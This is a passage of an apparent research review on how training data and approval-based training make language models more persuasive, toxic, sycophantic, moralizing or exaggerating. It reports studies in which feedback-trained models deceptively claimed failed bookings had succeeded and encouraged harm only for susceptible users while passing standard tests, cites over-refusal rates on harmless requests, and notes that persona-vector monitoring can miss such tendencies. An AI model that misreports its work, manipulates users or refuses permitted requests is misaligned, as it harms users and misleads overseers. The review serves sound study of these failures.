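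Another difficulty is that the simulated user always doubts the claim, so a model that contradicts people more often will score higher. The fine-tuned model told one user who opposed torture that it might sometimes be necessary, which could reflect a habit of persuading or a habit of disagreeing. Repeating the test with half the users starting as believers would help distinguish the two.

Even so, this is the best available evidence that persuasive writing can spread from harmless subjects to harmful ones. It applies less directly to viral posts, because the researchers presented each argument as the assistant's answer. A model that reads one-sided posts during pretraining learns that some people write this way, but it does not learn that an assistant should.

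#### Fine-tuning on malicious answers

Openly malicious training data had a larger effect. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the model on answers written to sound evil. Its attempt rate rose to 70% for conspiracy theories, 59% for undermining control of AI and 82% for plainly harmful acts. For harmless facts, the rate fell from 91% to 6%. The researchers interpret this drop as a sign that the model was promoting falsehoods, but the rate would also fall if the model stopped correcting users who doubted a fact.

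The researchers also tried to produce the same traits without training. They extracted persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits, and added them to that activity while the model answered. Vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up) gave the model those traits but did not reliably make it more persuasive. When the researchers added vectors at single layers, the clearest increase was from 24% to 28%, on conspiracy theories with the hallucination vector. Even a vector made from APE's own examples of persuasion had no consistent effect. Evil answers in the training data made the model try to persuade people of harmful claims, but an evil persona alone did not. Researchers also use persona vectors to monitor models, and monitoring only for these personas could miss a growing tendency to persuade.

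### Toxic text in pretraining

These experiments all changed a model that was already an assistant, but Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added hostile text to pretraining and then tried to remove its effects. They trained small models, with about a billion parameters, from scratch on web pages from C4 and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive discussion. They kept the amount of C4 text constant, varied the share of 4chan posts from 0 to 25% of the data, and trained two models for each mixture.

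The table compares models whose training data contained 0% and 10% 4chan posts. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean more toxic output. Toxigen and Real Toxicity Prompts are sets of prompts for testing toxicity.

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxigen: 0% / 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts: 0% / 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 |
| Asking for respectful output | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 |
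| Instruction tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 |

Without treatment, the 4chan posts made the model more toxic, as we would expect from next-token training. But after every treatment, the model trained with them was less toxic than the one trained only on C4. Preference training, which teaches a model to favor the better of two answers, made an especially large difference. With steering, toxicity was lowest at about 10% 4chan posts and rose again with more, though it stayed below that of the C4-only model.

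#### Why toxic data might help

Li and colleagues propose that a model needs to see enough toxic text to represent toxicity separately from other things. Models represent many features, such as a topic or a tone, as directions in their internal activity. They have more features than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

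E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, over all j ≠ i

Each v is a direction of length 1. Entanglement is 0 when a feature overlaps with no other and 1 when it shares a direction with another feature. Steering pushes the model's activity away from the toxic direction. If that direction has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for informal speech, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units away from informal speech. When the overlap is small, the same push removes toxicity with fewer side effects.

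The researchers first tested the idea on a tiny artificial model that had to fit 12 features into 4 dimensions, where the largest overlap between features must be at least √((12 − 4)/(11 × 4)), or 0.43. When one group of features was rare in the training data, those features were more entangled than the others, and they became less entangled as the researchers added more examples. In the real models, training on 4chan made simple classifiers that read the internal activity about one percentage point more accurate, on average, at identifying toxic text. Classifiers reading a few parts of the network became particularly accurate, which matters more for steering.

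This supports the mechanism but doesn't prove it, and the 4chan model's advantage partly disappears when we account for side effects. Li and colleagues measured damage to general language ability by the model's loss on ordinary web text. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model caused similar damage (losses of 2.85 and 2.88). At those settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3).

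The results mean that even if viral text makes a base model more hostile, the assistant built from it need not be more hostile. A model that is more toxic than another before post-training can be less toxic afterward, at least among small models. The model trained on viral tweets recovered poorly, but this does not contradict the results, because it was trained on the tweets after post-training and the lasting damage was mostly to abilities unrelated to toxicity.

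Outrage and moralizing may be harder to remove than toxicity. The method works only if some later step counteracts the unwanted style. Developers have long treated insults and slurs as faults, but an indignant answer that takes the user's side can look like a good one. If the people or programs that compare answers prefer it, preference training will make such answers more common.

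## Experiments that train models to win an audience

Several experiments have trained models directly on an audience's approval of what the models wrote. A model trained to imitate other people's viral posts stops changing once it matches them, but a model rewarded for popularity can keep changing for as long as its audience prefers one kind of message to another.

Training a model to imitate popular text may be enough to make its writing more popular. Dong and colleagues, who studied Brazilian videos about climate change, also fine-tuned models on YouTube comments. A model trained on the most-liked comments scored 7.25 on an estimate of engagement, compared with 2.20 for one trained on random comments. The estimate was based on similarity, not on real readers' responses, so the higher score may show little more than that the model copied its training text well.

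### Rejection fine-tuning

Imitation and reward meet in a method called rejection fine-tuning. For each topic the model writes several candidate messages, an audience picks the one it likes best, and the developer discards the rest. The model then trains on the winners, minimizing the average over all topics of

L = −log p(preferred message | topic)

This training uses the ordinary next-token loss on text selected by approval. It would be the same as training on the most-liked posts on each topic, except that the model wrote the candidates.

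A small calculation shows how fast this can change a model. Suppose that a share s of its messages are indignant, and that an indignant message beats a calm one with probability q. With two candidates per topic, the indignant share among the winners is

s² + 2s(1 − s)q

The first term covers topics where both candidates are indignant, and the second covers topics where only one is. If s is 5% and q is 0.6, the share rises to 6%. Even if indignant messages always won, one round would raise it only to 9.75%, just under double. But if the developer repeated the process with each new model and q stayed at 0.6, 25% of the messages would be indignant after ten rounds. A model that imitated a fixed collection of posts, 6% of them indignant, would stay at 6% however long it trained.

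### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) put two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, through one round of training to win an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign speeches for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. For every training item, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated readers voted on them. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each reader thought of the two messages.

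The models had instructions to stay faithful to their sources. GPT-4o checked their messages for several faults. The table shows the percentage of messages with each fault before training, after rejection fine-tuning, and after text feedback, in that order.

| Fault | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | 0.91 / 1.43 / 1.27 | 2.28 / 2.41 / 2.60 |
| Populist rhetoric (elections) | 26.69 / 30.01 / 29.87 | 23.02 / 24.45 / 24.97 |
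| Disinformation (elections) | 5.70 / 6.97 / 7.23 | 5.08 / 6.41 / 6.41 |
| Disinformation (social media) | 1.66 / 3.97 / 4.79 | 7.78 / 6.64 / 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts (social media) | 1.60 / 1.69 / 1.86 | 0.98 / 1.24 / 1.37 |

In the best-known result, a 7.5% boost in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The first figure is a difference in percentage points, while the second is a relative increase. After training, Qwen's posts won 57.5% of comparisons with the untrained model's, 7.5 points above an even split. Disinformation rose by 3.1 points, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. That is still a large increase, but it happened in only one of the two models. Llama's posts also became more popular, winning 52.4% of comparisons, while its disinformation rate fell by more than a quarter.

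The headline result for elections pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 12.5% increase in populist rhetoric, but the two figures come from different models. Llama gained the votes after training with text feedback. Populist rhetoric increased by 12.5% in Qwen after rejection fine-tuning, which raised Qwen's vote share by only 2.4 points.

#### What the checks measured

"Disinformation" here means only numbers or quantitative claims that GPT-4o found in a post but not in its source. One post put the deaths in a bombing at 80 when the article had reported at least 78. Such errors matter in news, and some are overstatements, but the check would miss exaggeration without numbers. The sales check is closer to the ordinary sense of overstatement. In one example, the trained models described a watch case as made from "high-quality materials" or silicone, neither of which was in the product description.

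Populist rhetoric is the measure most relevant to outrage. El and Zou checked for charged phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken". In their example, the untrained model's output described a candidate as a defender of the Constitution, while the trained versions' outputs attacked "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". The new wording blames a wrongdoer, as moral outrage does. But a cheerful promise to fight for the people would also count as populist, so the score can rise without more outrage.

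A mild preference for populist speeches is enough to explain the change. By the formula above, we would expect Qwen's rise from 26.7% to 30.0% if populist speeches beat other speeches 58% of the time and the model copied the winners exactly.

El and Zou had people check GPT-4o's verdicts on 20 messages for each fault. The verdicts matched the human labels on 18 of the 20 for four of the faults, and on 16 for encouraging unsafe acts. Half the messages in each sample had the fault, so these figures are weak evidence about false alarms when a fault is rare. A false-alarm rate of 1% would account for more than half of Qwen's original rate of 1.66%, and ten messages without the fault are too few to detect it. False alarms could produce an increase after training only if the trained models' style set off more of them.

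#### The simulated audience

GPT-4o-mini played all 20 readers, using short biographies of film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, so the readers may share a single model's preferences. El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist rhetoric and misrepresentation rose again on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

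The second experiment also gives an idea of the noise. The untrained models had no contact with either audience, so their rates should have been about the same in both experiments, but 23.0% of the untrained Llama's speeches were populist in one and 20.9% in the other. That 2.1-point difference is larger than the 1.4- to 2-point rise in Llama's rate after training on the film characters' choices. So no single populism figure in the table is convincing by itself. But the rate rose in all eight comparisons (two models, two training methods and two audiences), which makes a real effect likely, even though they share only four baselines.

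Real people judged only the sales pitches. El and Zou showed 49 pairs of product descriptions to participants, 38 of whom passed the attention checks. They chose the trained Llama's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to its 55.9% win rate with simulated readers. This is good evidence that simulated readers can stand in for real ones on this task. We can't infer from it whether voters like populist speeches or social media users like invented numbers, and real readers might notice and punish a false claim that a simulated reader can't check.

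The experiment has two further gaps as evidence about viral text. El and Zou did not train a comparison model on randomly chosen messages, so some of the changes may come from fine-tuning a model on its own output, regardless of what the audience preferred. They also tested the models only on the tasks they had trained them for, with prompts that asked for a persuasive pitch or a post that would get the most likes. A model could become more populist in campaign speeches but remain neutral when a user asks how elections work. The experiment is evidence about how models write when told to compete, and their default style may not have changed.

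### Rewriting the news for engagement

*Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) studies political news, a longer and more careful kind of text. It uses 13,508 widely shared *New York Times* articles from 2019 to 2021. GPT-4o-mini rated each article from 1 to 10 for how engaging and how politically divisive it was, so "engagement" here is a judgement about the text, not a count of clicks or shares. The model's ratings correlated fairly well with human ratings of about 1,000 of the articles (0.65 for engagement and 0.72 for polarization).

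An article rated one point more engaging was, on average, 1.09 points more polarizing. Adjusting for the articles' topics only lowered this figure to 1.07, so topic explains little of it. In the human ratings, the figure was lower, at 0.72, but still clearly positive.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o-mini to rewrite every article to be more engaging. The median engagement score rose from 8 to 9 and the median polarization score from 6 to 7. Mean polarization rose less, from 5.53 to 5.89, or about 0.15 standard deviations. When the researchers asked for less engaging versions, mean polarization fell to 3.09. This drop was much larger than the rise, perhaps because widely shared articles are already written to hold attention.

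Producing these rewrites involved no training, but Cheng and colleagues then used them to train Llama 3 8B. They first fine-tuned it to turn articles into the engaging versions, then used direct preference optimization to make it favor the more engaging version of each article. On 983 test articles, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash rated the trained model's versions 2.57 points more engaging and 1.75 points more polarizing than the originals.

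#### Training for two objectives

To limit the polarization, the researchers gave the model a combined objective

R = w_e r_e + w_p r_p, with w_e + w_p = 1

Here r_e rewards engagement, r_p is a learned score that is higher for less polarizing text, and the weights express how much a publisher cares about each. For a pair in which version A is more engaging than version B, the training loss is

L = −log σ([βΔ − w_p(r_p(A) − r_p(B))] / w_e)

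Δ measures how far training has moved the model toward A and away from B. β is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability. If w_p is zero, the loss reduces to −log σ(βΔ), and only engagement counts.

The effect of the extra term depends on whether the more engaging version is also more polarizing. Suppose both weights are 0.5, and the more engaging version, A, scores 2 points lower than B on r_p because it is more divisive. Before training, Δ is zero, so the number inside σ is 0.5 × 2 / 0.5 = 2 and the loss is 0.13, compared with 0.69 for a pair that is equally polarizing. Training therefore pushes the model toward A only about a quarter as hard as it would for the equal pair. If A were less polarizing than B, the sign would reverse and the push would be stronger than for the equal pair. The model therefore learns most from articles that are engaging without being divisive.

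| Average change from the original article | Engagement only | Both objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +2.57 | +2.13 |
| Polarization | +1.75 | +0.80 |

With equal weights, the two-objective model gave up 17% of the gain in engagement and avoided 54% of the rise in polarization. When the researchers started from a model fine-tuned to write less polarizing articles, the two-objective version was 0.78 points less polarizing than the original articles and about as engaging, so a publisher that isn't trying to increase engagement can reduce polarization with almost no loss of engagement.

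Reducing polarization further lowers engagement considerably. The researchers trained nine models with polarization weights from 0.1 to 0.9. Their regressions imply that moving from the lowest weight to the highest lowers polarization by about 0.6 points and engagement by about 1.1.

The remedy works because the features that make an article engaging differ from those that make it divisive. Cheng and colleagues had Gemini score the test articles on 12 features of style and content. Strong openings and narrative structure best explained engagement, while provocative language and a lack of balance best explained polarization. The two-objective model generally used less provocative language and gave more balanced accounts. In one example about coronavirus tests in Washington, the engagement-only model used the phrases "startling revelation" and "chilling message", while the two-objective model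 used "a stark divide". A model can evidently learn an engaging style without an outraged one, at least when someone measures both and trains for the difference.

These results depend on a language model's idea of what engages readers. GPT-4o-mini wrote both versions in each training pair, and the less engaging ones were deliberately dull and much less polarizing. A model trained on these pairs may have learned GPT-4o-mini's exaggerated idea of an engaging article. Real readers might engage with something else, and the researchers did not publish the articles to find out.

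### Approval from users

Many chatbot companies ask users to rate individual replies. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied how training on such ratings might change a model's behavior. They trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, who talked to it about their problems, booked travel, asked for advice or discussed politics. After a few rounds of training, the model encouraged drug use and violence when users seemed to want encouragement, and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. In the political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.

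In the conversations about personal problems, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them. On standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), it scored no differently from the original model. If a model learned to express outrage only to people who seem likely to approve, a test that averages over ordinary users could also miss it.

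The researchers wrote the simulated users to reward bad behavior, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from such feedback, not how often real people give it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) used real feedback from Meta's chatbot, where users mark about one reply in a thousand with a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues trained a program to predict hearts and used it, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety, to train Llama 3 70B. For each prompt, the model wrote four candidate replies and learned from the selected one, a method similar to rejection fine-tuning.

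In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the model trained hardest for hearts received them on 0.128% of replies, up 28% from 0.100%. Its replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model began to say goodbye unprompted. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the model asked about half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues report no increase in anger, but they looked mainly at positive tone and would probably not have noticed a rise in moralizing.

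#### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company began withdrawing it three days later. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Because OpenAI made several changes at once, we can't tell from this episode how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

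Users who tried the update before its release liked it. Some expert testers thought its behavior seemed slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because the numbers were favorable.

OpenAI says that besides flattering users, the model was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The model endorsed anger that the user already felt. This is the most direct evidence here that training partly on approval can lead a widely used assistant to encourage anger, although OpenAI published no measurements of it.

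#### Where sycophancy comes from

More recent work suggests that people favor flattery less than the GPT-4o episode might imply. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections in which people had chosen between model replies. They measured how often the chosen reply was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus how often it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection designed to capture diverse values. In all three, the most common result was that the two replies were equally agreeable, and much of the preference for agreement was for agreement with claims that deserved it.

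Moral claims are a partial exception. When a user made an invalid claim about morality or personal relationships, people in Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. The preference was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred replies that agreed less. Chatbot Arena's ratings come from people judging answers in an open contest between models, which resembles a thumbs-up button more than the other two collections do. A model trained on such ratings might learn to agree with a user who condemns their boss over one curt email. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings to test this.

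They trained a small model using scores from an automated judge. Telling the judge to value qualities such as empathy and supportiveness raised the model's inappropriate agreement by about 3 points compared with telling it to play them down. Placing a profile of the user before the question had a larger effect, raising inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models with no further training. A sycophantic reply from a finished assistant may therefore depend more on what the assistant has been told about the user than on how people rated its earlier replies.

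Some of this tendency appears before models are trained on ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions to test 13 versions of open models from different points in training. Every base model shifted its answer toward one suggested in the prompt, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Abandoning a correct answer because the user objected was largely absent from base models but appeared in every post-trained version. Those included versions fine-tuned on example answers but not yet given preference training, so training on approval can't be the only cause.

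### Flattery in private, outrage in public

Approval in a private chat may reward different writing from approval on social media. People can share an outraged post to show others which side they are on, but a thumbs-up in a chat can't do this because nobody else sees it. A chatbot can also adapt its reply to one person's opinions, and can easily praise that person. A post has to please thousands of people at once, and it may be easier to do that by condemning somebody they all dislike than by praising them.

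The evidence only loosely fits this contrast between private and public approval. Training for hearts made Meta's chatbot cheerful, and training for simulated voters' approval made campaign speeches more populist, but the experiments also differed in their models, tasks and audiences. The type of reaction matters too. A heart expresses affection, so rewarding hearts would probably favor warmth even in public, while rewarding the number of comments might favor condemnation, as it did with news videos. Rewarding long conversations might give a chatbot a different personality from rewarding hearts, since training for hearts taught a model to end conversations.

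Flattery and outrage overlap when the user is already angry. If someone writes that an airline's staff are criminals because a flight was late, the most flattering reply is to join in. A model that does this might still answer a neutral question about delayed flights calmly, so researchers would need to test it with both angry and neutral users.

None of the experiments described here directly compared training on private approval with training on public approval, so the idea that models learn flattery from private approval and outrage from public approval remains a plausible guess. A direct comparison would train two copies of one model on the same set of candidate replies, one using private ratings from the people who asked the questions and the other using how often readers shared the replies in public.

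## Audits of outrage, moralizing and exaggeration in released models

When an audit finds that a released model moralizes or exaggerates, the behavior could come from pretraining text, post-training or the auditor's prompt. Comparing models, prompts and versions sometimes narrows down the cause.

### Anger at unfairness

In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) studied reactions to unfairness with a game in which 4,068 model agents and 1,159 adults watched one player divide 30 points with another, either equally or in the divider's favor, by at most 20 to 10. Each observer had 10 points and could give up between 0 and 9 of them to wipe out the divider's earnings, but gained nothing by doing so. In most versions, observers also rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were, on scales from −100 to +100.

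The agents came from only four models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and o3-mini, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. The researchers made 1,017 agents from each model by giving it the age, gender and personality scores of different human participants. The newest model dates from May 2025.

After unfair splits, the models' ratings were 19 to 48 points more negative than people's. The odds of punishing were 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, and 45 times as high for R1. People punished more often as the split became more unequal, while the models' punishment rates jumped as soon as the split reached 16 to 14 and then stayed high. The models also gave less weight than people did to the cost of punishing, and GPT-3.5 Turbo even punished more often when punishing cost more. Removing the personality profiles from the prompts made the models less like people, so the profiles do not explain the gap.

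A rating of −60 is very different from outraged prose because it doesn't blame anyone and could just as well express sympathy for the player who got less. Punishment is closer to the definition of outrage, but a model could follow the rule "punish every unequal split" without writing an angry sentence. The nearest thing to prose in the experiment is R1's written reasoning, which used emotional words more often than people's explanations did, in a task with repeated questions about feelings. The game doesn't show whether any of these models would respond indignantly to an ordinary question about an unfair employer.

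Asking for the ratings made both people and models punish more. Liu and colleagues argue that the models therefore did not merely inherit the link between emotion and punishment from their training text. But training text could still explain the result, because once a model has written "−80", that number is part of its context. People who have just said they are upset are probably more likely to punish, and next-token training would teach a model to continue in the same way.

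Emotional words in a prompt can change a model's moral judgement too. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added an unexplained emotion to each of 4,678 contested situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. One example is "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy". Positive emotions raised the ratings given by Qwen3-8B, a small model, by 1.21 points on a seven-point scale of moral acceptability, and negative emotions lowered them by 1.15. The ratings given by GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, two much more capable models, changed far less. Human raters showed no systematic shift.

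Saim and Jiang suggest that models absorb these associations from emotional moral arguments in their training text. The more capable models were presumably trained on such arguments too, so if pretraining does create these associations, something else about those models weakens them. The effect also differs from joining in a user's outrage, because a model that shows it would judge a user's own conduct more harshly if the user admitted to acting in anger.

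### Moral language, lecturing and refusals

Arguments written by Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's most capable model in early 2024, contained more moral language than arguments written by people. *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farre, 2024) reports this result, using data from an experiment with 1,251 participants. The model used more words of both moral approval and moral condemnation, but its arguments were not significantly more or less emotional. Anthropic's *measuring model persuasiveness* found no statistically significant difference in persuasiveness between arguments by Claude 3 Opus and those by people.

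The model's arguments had extra moral language without extra emotion. We would expect a different pattern from a model that had picked up the style of viral posts, because in the 2017 study of Twitter, words that were both moral and emotional predicted more retweets, while words that were moral but not emotional made little difference. The arguments were also written to persuade, so the finding doesn't show that the model moralizes when nobody has asked for an argument.

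Requests for personal advice are a better test of that. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared models' replies to posts about relationships with those of a Reddit community. The models mentioned "red flags" about as often as the community did, but rarely advised leaving. Where a commenter wrote "He doesn't respect you", a model would tell the user that feeling hurt was understandable and valid. On this evidence, the models condemn people much less readily than the commenters do.

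The models were preachy in another way, though. They used the language of therapy on every topic, while commenters used it for some topics and hardly at all for others. The coefficient of variation across topics (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.99 for the commenters and 0.39 for the models. When asked how a couple should share expenses, one model gave a mild lecture, in therapeutic rather than moral terms, on the importance of honoring "your own boundaries".

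Post-training is the most likely source of this pattern. A model that had learned its tone by imitating Reddit would vary it with the topic, as the commenters did. Instead, the tone stays much the same, which fits the single consistent voice that Kang and colleagues attribute to post-training.

A supportive reply can also strengthen a user's anger by agreeing that someone else is to blame. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) rates this on a four-point scale. A reply scores 1 if it takes no moral position, 2 if it calls the other person's conduct "unfair", and 3 if it adds emphasis, as in "completely wrong". It scores 4 if it condemns the person's character or sets the user against "people like that". Telling users that their hurt feelings are valid would score 1, so a model can be very sympathetic without endorsing any blame.

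A model also moralizes when it refuses a harmless request as if it were wrong. In 2023, Röttger and colleagues tested this with XSTest, a set of 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright with Meta's standard safety instructions in its prompt and 14% without them, so the prompt accounted for more than half of the refusals. The rest probably came from post-training, since base models seldom refuse anything. These figures are weak evidence about moralizing in current assistants, because Llama 2 is old and a model can refuse without moralizing.

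### How assistants argue when nobody asks them to

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) looked for persuasive techniques in ordinary conversations with language models. They took the ten most upvoted posts from each of four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of difficult subjects, and turned each post into a question. Five models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, then discussed the questions with simulated users. One of the five, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, also labeled the techniques in every reply, including its own.

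Of 7,657 replies written without any instruction to persuade, 7,654 contained at least one of 40 persuasion techniques, a list that includes giving reasons, citing evidence and encouraging the user. Logical appeals were the most common, appearing in 69% of replies. Their rate was highest, at 82%, on questions from the forum for simple explanations, where there is usually no opinion to change. Many of these replies would therefore not count as persuasion attempts under this report's definition, which requires arguing for a position.

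For comparison with people, the researchers labeled 372 of the most upvoted Reddit comments on the same posts. Only 63% contained any technique, and 23% contained a logical appeal. Appeals to negative emotion were 10 percentage points more common in the comments than in the models' replies. Some commenters used threats, which the models never did.

Those comments are text selected for popularity, though Poungpeth and colleagues didn't compare them with less popular comments. If assistants had taken their default style from text like this, we would expect them to express more negative emotion and give fewer reasons than they do. Such text could still have had a large influence on the base models, which post-training then removed.

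Of the models compared, Qwen3 used the most affirmation and positive emotion, while Claude Sonnet 4 relied the most on logic and evidence. Poungpeth and colleagues conclude that training choices shape these styles. That seems right, but comparing models from different developers can't separate the effects of post-training from those of pretraining data.

When told to be as persuasive as possible, the models used logical appeals even more often. Framing, which presents the facts in a chosen light, rose by 18 percentage points from its usual 34%. Prompts for the user to reflect fell by 18 points, to under 4%. Tests that instruct a model to persuade are therefore a poor guide to how it writes by default.

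*Mind What You Ask For* (Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2025) reports that 12 models, the newest from 2024, used rational persuasion more than emotional persuasion when the prompt specified neither. But even this "baseline" prompt told the model to convince someone on a controversial subject, such as abortion or the death penalty.

The baseline answers had the smallest share of emotional words overall and the fewest words associated with reasoning. In most of the models, though, they contained more anger words than the answers to either of the more specific prompts, including the one that asked for emotional arguments. Anger may therefore be a more natural part of a model's political arguments than its generally unemotional style suggests. The subjects may also explain some of the anger words, since it is hard to argue about the death penalty without mentioning things that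 make people angry.

### Exaggerated science

The evidence for exaggeration is stronger. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts from leading scientific and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They classed a conclusion as generalized if it did any of three things:

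- described a whole category without saying how many of its members it meant, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- put a result in the present tense
- recommended an action.

For example, one abstract reported that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option".

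The table shows results for 100 medical abstracts, 20% of which already had a generalized conclusion. The "accuracy" prompt included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Generalized conclusions, simple prompt | Generalized conclusions, accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
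| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Experts had written summaries of the full articles for a medical newsletter, and these were not significantly more generalized than the articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

These percentages overstate how often the models misled anyone. A change from "coffee did not result in" to "coffee does not increase" counts as a generalization, even if the evidence fully supports the broader claim. Peters and Chin-Yee used the original text as the standard, which is fair for a summary, and did not judge whether the broader claims were justified. They also note that many of these claims kept words such as "may" or "suggests".

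In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Peters and Chin-Yee offer two explanations that involve training. Chin-Yee suggests that models learn to overgeneralize from their training texts, since scientists overgeneralize too. Peters suggests that people who rate answers during fine-tuning prefer those that sound helpful and widely applicable. Their study tested neither explanation. Learning from training texts alone doesn't easily explain why the models overgeneralized more than the experts, though news stories and press releases in the training data may overgeneralize more than the experts' summaries do. The large differences between models could come from post-training or from different pretraining data.

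The same model could exaggerate much more or less depending on how someone used it, so some of the effect does not come from training. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, and the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Asking for accuracy made the models in the table other than Claude exaggerate more.

*Generics in science communication* (2026) adds another possible cause of overstatement. Models rated scientific conclusions, and generic claims such as "parental warmth is protective", more highly than laypeople or experts did. A model that rates sweeping claims as more credible than people do may be less likely to qualify them. The paper suggests that developers may have caused this by training models to treat scientific sources as reliable, as a defense against misinformation. This cause would not involve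 viral text.

#### Newer models

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested current systems on the harder task of reading many sources and writing a report with citations. They call a claim "smoothed" if part of the evidence supports it but the claim as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants. This is almost exactly what overstatement means in this report.

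Their program extracts a report's main conclusions. For each conclusion, one model searches the cited documents for support, and another searches them for exceptions, limits and contrary findings. The program groups the evidence by subject, and a judge model compares it with the conclusion and scores the smoothing from 1 (none) to 5. A score of 3 or more means the conclusion is materially misleading, and 4 or more means the smoothing is severe. The table gives the results for the largest of four sets of questions.

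| System | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 27% | 2% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST (open source) | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu (open source) | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

Overstatement is therefore still common in 2026. Claude models were the most faithful in the 2025 study, but here the two GPT systems did much better than the two Claude systems. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the reversal makes it less likely that shared web text gives some developers' models a fixed tendency to exaggerate.

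Gemini's result may be partly due to the method. Its reports cited two to five times as many documents as the GPT systems' reports, so the skeptical model had more places to find a contrary result. But within each system, reports that cited more documents scored hardly any worse, so the number of documents probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

Singha Roy and colleagues also find that reading full documents can reduce smoothing. Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and a system that hasn't read a page can easily miss its caveats, whatever text it trained on. Yet Luna had one of the lowest scores, so citing unopened pages can't be the main reason some systems exaggerate more than others.

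### Posts in the prompt

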